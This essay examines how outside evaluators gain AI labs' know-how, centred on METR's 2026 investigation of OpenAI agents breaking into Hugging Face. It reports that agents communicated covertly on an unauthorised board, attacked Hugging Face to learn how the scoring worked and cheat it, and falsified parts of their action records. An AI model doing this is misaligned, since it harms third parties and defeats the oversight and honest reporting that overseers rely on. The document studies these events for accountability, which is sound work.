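In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR on contract. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. The investigators published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

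The arrangement differed from the questionnaire in almost every way except its treatment of training:

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from internal agents at four companies | One incident at OpenAI |
| How METR asked | Written questions, each justified in advance | Seven agreed questions, then requests and conversations on site |
| Who answered | Company contacts, after lawyers and communications staff had looked | Nine researchers, in person |
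| Raw records | Some incidents that companies reported privately | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other |
| Training | No open question about it | Its role in causing the behaviour was out of scope |
| Redaction | At the companies' discretion | At OpenAI's discretion, with a public statement about important cuts |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. Agents also falsified small parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts.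 About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

How the investigators got their evidence matters more to the argument about outsiders than what they found. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and part of the message board on their first visit. When they asked for more, they received about 200 more transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full record of the board. They told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how staff had put the data together or what was missing.

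After their second visit, METR's investigators measured how much their transcripts were missing. They took 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in the transcripts they had. OpenAI searched harder and matched six. It then repeated the test with a much larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity. Staff had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of specific steps in the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR estimates that the final set includes the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

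A questionnaire would probably not have exposed that gap, because OpenAI's researchers could have answered in good faith that they had supplied the relevant transcripts. The investigators found the problem by checking two sets of raw records against each other, and were able to go back and correct it.

The conversations also helped. The investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had assembled the data, which nobody could have worked out from the files, and they needed enough interactional expertise to know what to ask for. This gives some support, but not much, to the third step of the argument, that know-how passes only through personal contact. Six days on site were enough, and missing files held the investigators back for most of that time. During the first two visits, they thought a name that kept appearing on the message board was a phase of some large project. They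 learned on the third visit that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

### What stayed out of scope

OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training or how to correct it. It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used that model.

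METR had wanted such investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate whether particular reinforcement learning runs had taught a model to misbehave, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

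So METR learned in detail what the agents did, but very little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. A safety researcher trying to prevent another incident would need that explanation more than the chronology. This supports the first two steps of the argument, that labs hold unpublished know-how and that some of it bears on safety. However, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the redacted context would have explained. The missing information was also concealed rather than tacit, because OpenAI must have already put it into words to be able to redact it.

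In a comment on METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and a law to compel it if companies refused. METR praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts in the middle of its own inquiry and called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR also admits to a conflict, because its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An agency with the legal power to compel access would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

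METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed them because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, did most of the reading and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts were lying but was not confident it would have noticed if they were.

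METR published all this, along with a timeline of the visits and an appendix on method, but withheld its prompts and code. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred, so METR replaced others with labeled paraphrases. OpenAI also had part of one agent's name removed as intellectual property. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

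### Publishing the evidence

A month after the investigation, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should always publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thought it was too early for outside groups to verify the companies' safety claims, as many people wanted, because the claims were too vague to prove or disprove and there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argued that outside investigators should instead work like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways, and then show that evidence.

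If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, other people have to trust its judgement on questions that experts disagree about. They also can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, and a company would prefer to hire the lenient one. If the evaluator publishes its evidence too, scientists outside the companies can reach their own conclusions. Cotra values their involvement because they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain much less than company staff from moving fast.

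Cotra also thinks the labs would benefit. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems such as alignment training or monitoring. Sharing details privately is socially and legally awkward, so competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. These usually contain too little detail for the researchers to copy a method and test it on their own models.

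Cotra formed this impression from conversations rather than a survey, but she is well placed to judge, and it weakens the third step of the argument. Staff at rival labs have more chances than most people to pick up know-how in person, from friends and from colleagues who change employer, yet they still rely mainly on documents. However, they can fill gaps in a document by trying a half-described method on a large model of their own. University groups are less equipped to do this, so the same document may not be enough for a doctoral student.

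Cotra says that a careful reader's interpretation of the Hugging Face report is about as good as her own. If she is right, she learned little in six days at OpenAI that she could not write down. But she may be too modest, because she had read the quotations that OpenAI withheld and talked to the researchers, and people with that kind of access often misjudge how much it helped.

### Trade secrets

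A company has more reason to control public documents the more its rivals learn from them. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

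The companies worried most that evaluators working on their premises might carry what they learned to a competitor. Two ideas under discussion were to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. Either would protect secrets but somewhat hinder the investigation. Staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching. An evaluator who knows two labs can notice that one does something the other has never mentioned, which is one of the few ways to discover a question she would not have thought to ask.

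*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports at first. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts only confidential details and that evaluators are free to say so when the cuts are large. One of Reuters' sources thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Three days earlier, both companies were still asking for strict control.

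A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A likely example is how a lab grades its agents' work during training. A competitor could use this information to train better agents, and a safety researcher could use it to see whether the lab had been rewarding its agents for cheating. But the Hugging Face investigation suggests that the overlap is limited. OpenAI let METR publish nearly everything important about what the agents had done, and the serious restrictions concerned training.

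Rival labs would be the best-qualified evaluators because they would know what to ask about training, but they are also the people to whom a company would least want to show its methods. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing to test each other's AI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Investigations like these depend on employees willing to explain things to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

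ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

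OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its explanation only verbally. Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

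In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the story about Astra's architecture to the press. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was making its policies for it as the work went on, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the letter, Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

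The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal could describe the same conduct. If he told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, the company would call that a breach of its information policy, and he could reasonably say he was doing his job under unfinished rules. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether he overstepped.

Whoever is right, the dismissal may make other employees more guarded, since an engineer who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator has good reason to answer only what is asked. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups. They also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow outside auditors' access, although Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They argue that close communication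 was essential to building trust during the investigation, though they have an obvious interest in defending their own contacts with evaluators. The Glasgow physicists similarly came to trust the Russian sapphire measurements by working beside the people who made them.

### Auditors by the end of the year

On 3 December 2026, the heads of the Trump administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines for parts of their accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and the dates for control standards and board reviews are in January. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding.

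The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. Cotra had warned against this order in September, because an auditor can check a company only against something definite. The content of the standards matters too. If they amount to a list of specific controls, an auditor will be in the same position as METR with its questionnaire. She can check every control on the list, but will have no reason to check anything that nobody thought to include.

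## AI models as carriers of research skill

The auditors will mostly have to question a lab's staff, as METR did. The classic studies likewise looked for skill in people, who take it with them when they leave or die. But people now do only part of the work at a frontier lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

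A company can copy a model's weights exactly, and the model's skill is copied with them. Nobody has to put the skill into words or spend ten years beside a senior colleague to pass it on, whereas a weapon designer's judgement can't be copied this way. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a model can have tacit knowledge, in the sense that structures inside it make it follow rules that nobody can simply read off. In one experiment she discusses, researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and it then described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to get there. Budding grants that "knowledge" is a disputed word for this. For outside safety researchers, the practical issue is how good models are at research and who can use the best ones.

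### How TasteVal measures experimental judgement

AI researchers use the term research taste for the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure the last two. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting pre-training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the details secret so that future models could not learn the answers. The goal of a sample task, which they published but did not use, is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. All nine languages count equally in the score, but the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so part of the task is deciding how often to repeat them.

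The person or model taking the test describes each experiment in words instead of writing code, and a fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 runs it on a single GPU and reports the result without advice. Nobody tells the coding agent whether it is working for a person or a model. Another model rejects any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time.

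Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each one to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

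$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here s is the worse of the two final scores, and C is the GPU time each side needed to reach it. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, M is 2. Most models made six attempts at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn combined the ratios with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 1 on another give 2. This direct comparison gives a model no credit for going beyond the expert's best score, so they compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the results.

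Claude Opus 5.5, which is publicly available, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every fourteen months before that. Their final scores, regardless of the computing used, have improved more steadily, doubling relative to the experts' about every fifteen months.

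Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a skill closer to the weapon designers' feel for what would work. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the main study and asked them to predict the scores. Random variation in the scores made some error unavoidable. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from guessing that each score would stay the same as last time.

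### What the measure leaves out

In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested how well models choose problems themselves, in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. This test measures how well a model predicts what researchers in a field will do, which may not be the best research to do.

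TasteVal also gives a quick and reliable score after each experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. The tasks were also small enough to run on one GPU, far below the scale of a production run.

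None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this reflects the tasks more than any difference between models and people.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The Glasgow physicists had learned similar patience from Checkhov.

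### Putting experts' unspoken rules into words

Models may also help people learn what experts cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this on tutors who correct young children's math mistakes. In one example, a tutor has to reply to a child who works out 6 times 9 plus 2 as 99.

Earlier researchers interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. For the new study, GPT-4o wrote its own guides, some of them after reading 320 tutoring conversations, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert. About 450 people who had never tutored mathematics then each replied to five mistakes, using either one of the guides or no guide. GPT-4o scored every reply out of 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average gap between the novices and the experts.

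| Guide given to novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Experts' own three-step guide | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices using GPT-4o's guide did about as well as the experts. That guide's advantage over the one the experts wrote came mainly from more caring replies, and the difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's guide had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement, while the experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as one of many options. A model may favour replies written with its own guide when it marks them, although the results were similar with models from other companies.

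Encouraging a child is very different from knowing when to stop a training run. But if the method also works for technical skills, it weakens the third step of the argument about outsiders, that know-how passes only through personal contact. It would also favour whoever has the records, because GPT-4o's guide was no better than the experts' own when it was written without the conversations. An outsider who asks a public chatbot how labs rescue failing runs is in much the same position, unless the chatbot's training data included such records. She could try the method on the logbooks that Marin and other open projects have published, though she would learn those teams' habits and not a frontier lab's.

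### Collins and Thorne on expert talk

Harry Collins doubts that written records contain enough to convey research skill. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them said the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the argument resembled attacks on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously. The journal's authors also mostly cited one another. A program could count these citations, but nobody could specify the number at which a journal should be distrusted.

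Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make these judgements by talking in small groups of experts who trust one another. Models don't take part in these conversations. They learn from written text, where a new idea barely appears at first. A model that dismissed every unusual paper would also miss the rare good one. Physicists know they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, and they sometimes briefly consider a strange idea if they respect the person who proposed it.

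Collins and Thorne claim that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more answers. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one with a car and two with goats, and can switch after the host reveals a goat. In the new version, the contestants were survivors of an apocalypse. Every model gave the usual advice to switch, which improves the chance of winning the car. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted realised that a survivor might prefer a goat.

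Those models are old, and later results count against the claim. Opus 5.5 did well on the TasteVal tasks, though no solutions to them existed online. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. Collins and Thorne could reply that they always expected machines to do well in fields with fixed rules, where research means solving set puzzles. They could count both results as examples, because a proof is right or wrong and each TasteVal task has a score.

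Much safety research has no such score, and there the evidence better supports Collins and Thorne. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers compare research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give about 50. They estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 per cent.

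Discussion also seems to have helped the researchers. Their estimated agreement rose from 53 per cent to 68 per cent after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. The confidence filter may explain part of the rise, and some discussions merely revealed that one person had misread a proposal. The researchers could also agree and still be wrong. Still, an outsider choosing what to study should probably trust a few hours of discussion with experienced colleagues more than a model's ranking.

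Collins and Thorne concede that someone could place a model in an expert group to learn from its conversations, the way Collins learned for 45 years. They think it would still lack the members' earlier training in physics, and they worry about how anyone would control what it picked up. A frontier lab could try this more easily than they suggest. They count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and lab staff write many of them. An internal model trained on these messages would have access to expert conversation that outsiders' models lack.

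### What outsiders can buy

Public models might do for AI research what kits and machines did for laboratory techniques. TasteVal is fairly good evidence that they already do so for well-defined experiments. For a few hundred dollars, an outsider can have a model design a series of experiments about as well as some former lab employees would. This weakens the fourth step of the argument, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time, because they may be able to find a method by experiment even if nobody tells them what it is.

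An outside safety researcher will not always get the help she wants from a model. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of the eight tasks, but don't say which one. Safety researchers often deliberately train models to misbehave, and a cautious public model might refuse to help with that too. Lab staff may have versions that refuse less.

Money matters as well. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A university group would struggle to pay that for each member. Extra spending may also buy better judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it began to write down its predictions and stopping conditions beforehand. This cost 53 per cent more and raised its efficiency by an estimated 38 per cent, though the true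 gain could have been zero.

Someone who relies on a model may also learn less. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. The paper calls AI results that no person has really grasped "rootless". A safety researcher could publish such a result without getting better at spotting a weak claim in a lab's risk report.

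### What stays with the labs' own agents

There is also some evidence that labs now keep part of their know-how in agents rather than in conversation between staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen this year at the office hours several of its teams set up for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human support channel where those questions have gone instead.

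This is OpenAI's account of its own work, and it doesn't show where the agents' skill comes from. They may have learned from records of how OpenAI staff solved earlier problems, in which case outsiders cannot reproduce that skill without those records. Or they may find faults by reading the code, as a public model could do with an outsider's own code. Staff also still set the research priorities, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

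If agents do replace the office hours, a visitor to the lab will have fewer conversations to learn from. But an agent's log records much of what a specialist would once have told a colleague and then forgotten, so that know-how becomes explicit even if the lab keeps it secret. These logs support the first step of the argument, that labs hold unpublished know-how, but further weaken the third step.

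Labs also have newer models than the public does. At the recent doubling rate on TasteVal, a seven-week lead would make an internal model about 1.45 times as efficient at experiments as the best public one, which is a useful but fairly small advantage. Labs' private records could help much more, or very little. A lab could test this by giving one public model the same failing training run twice, once with the company's logs and once without.
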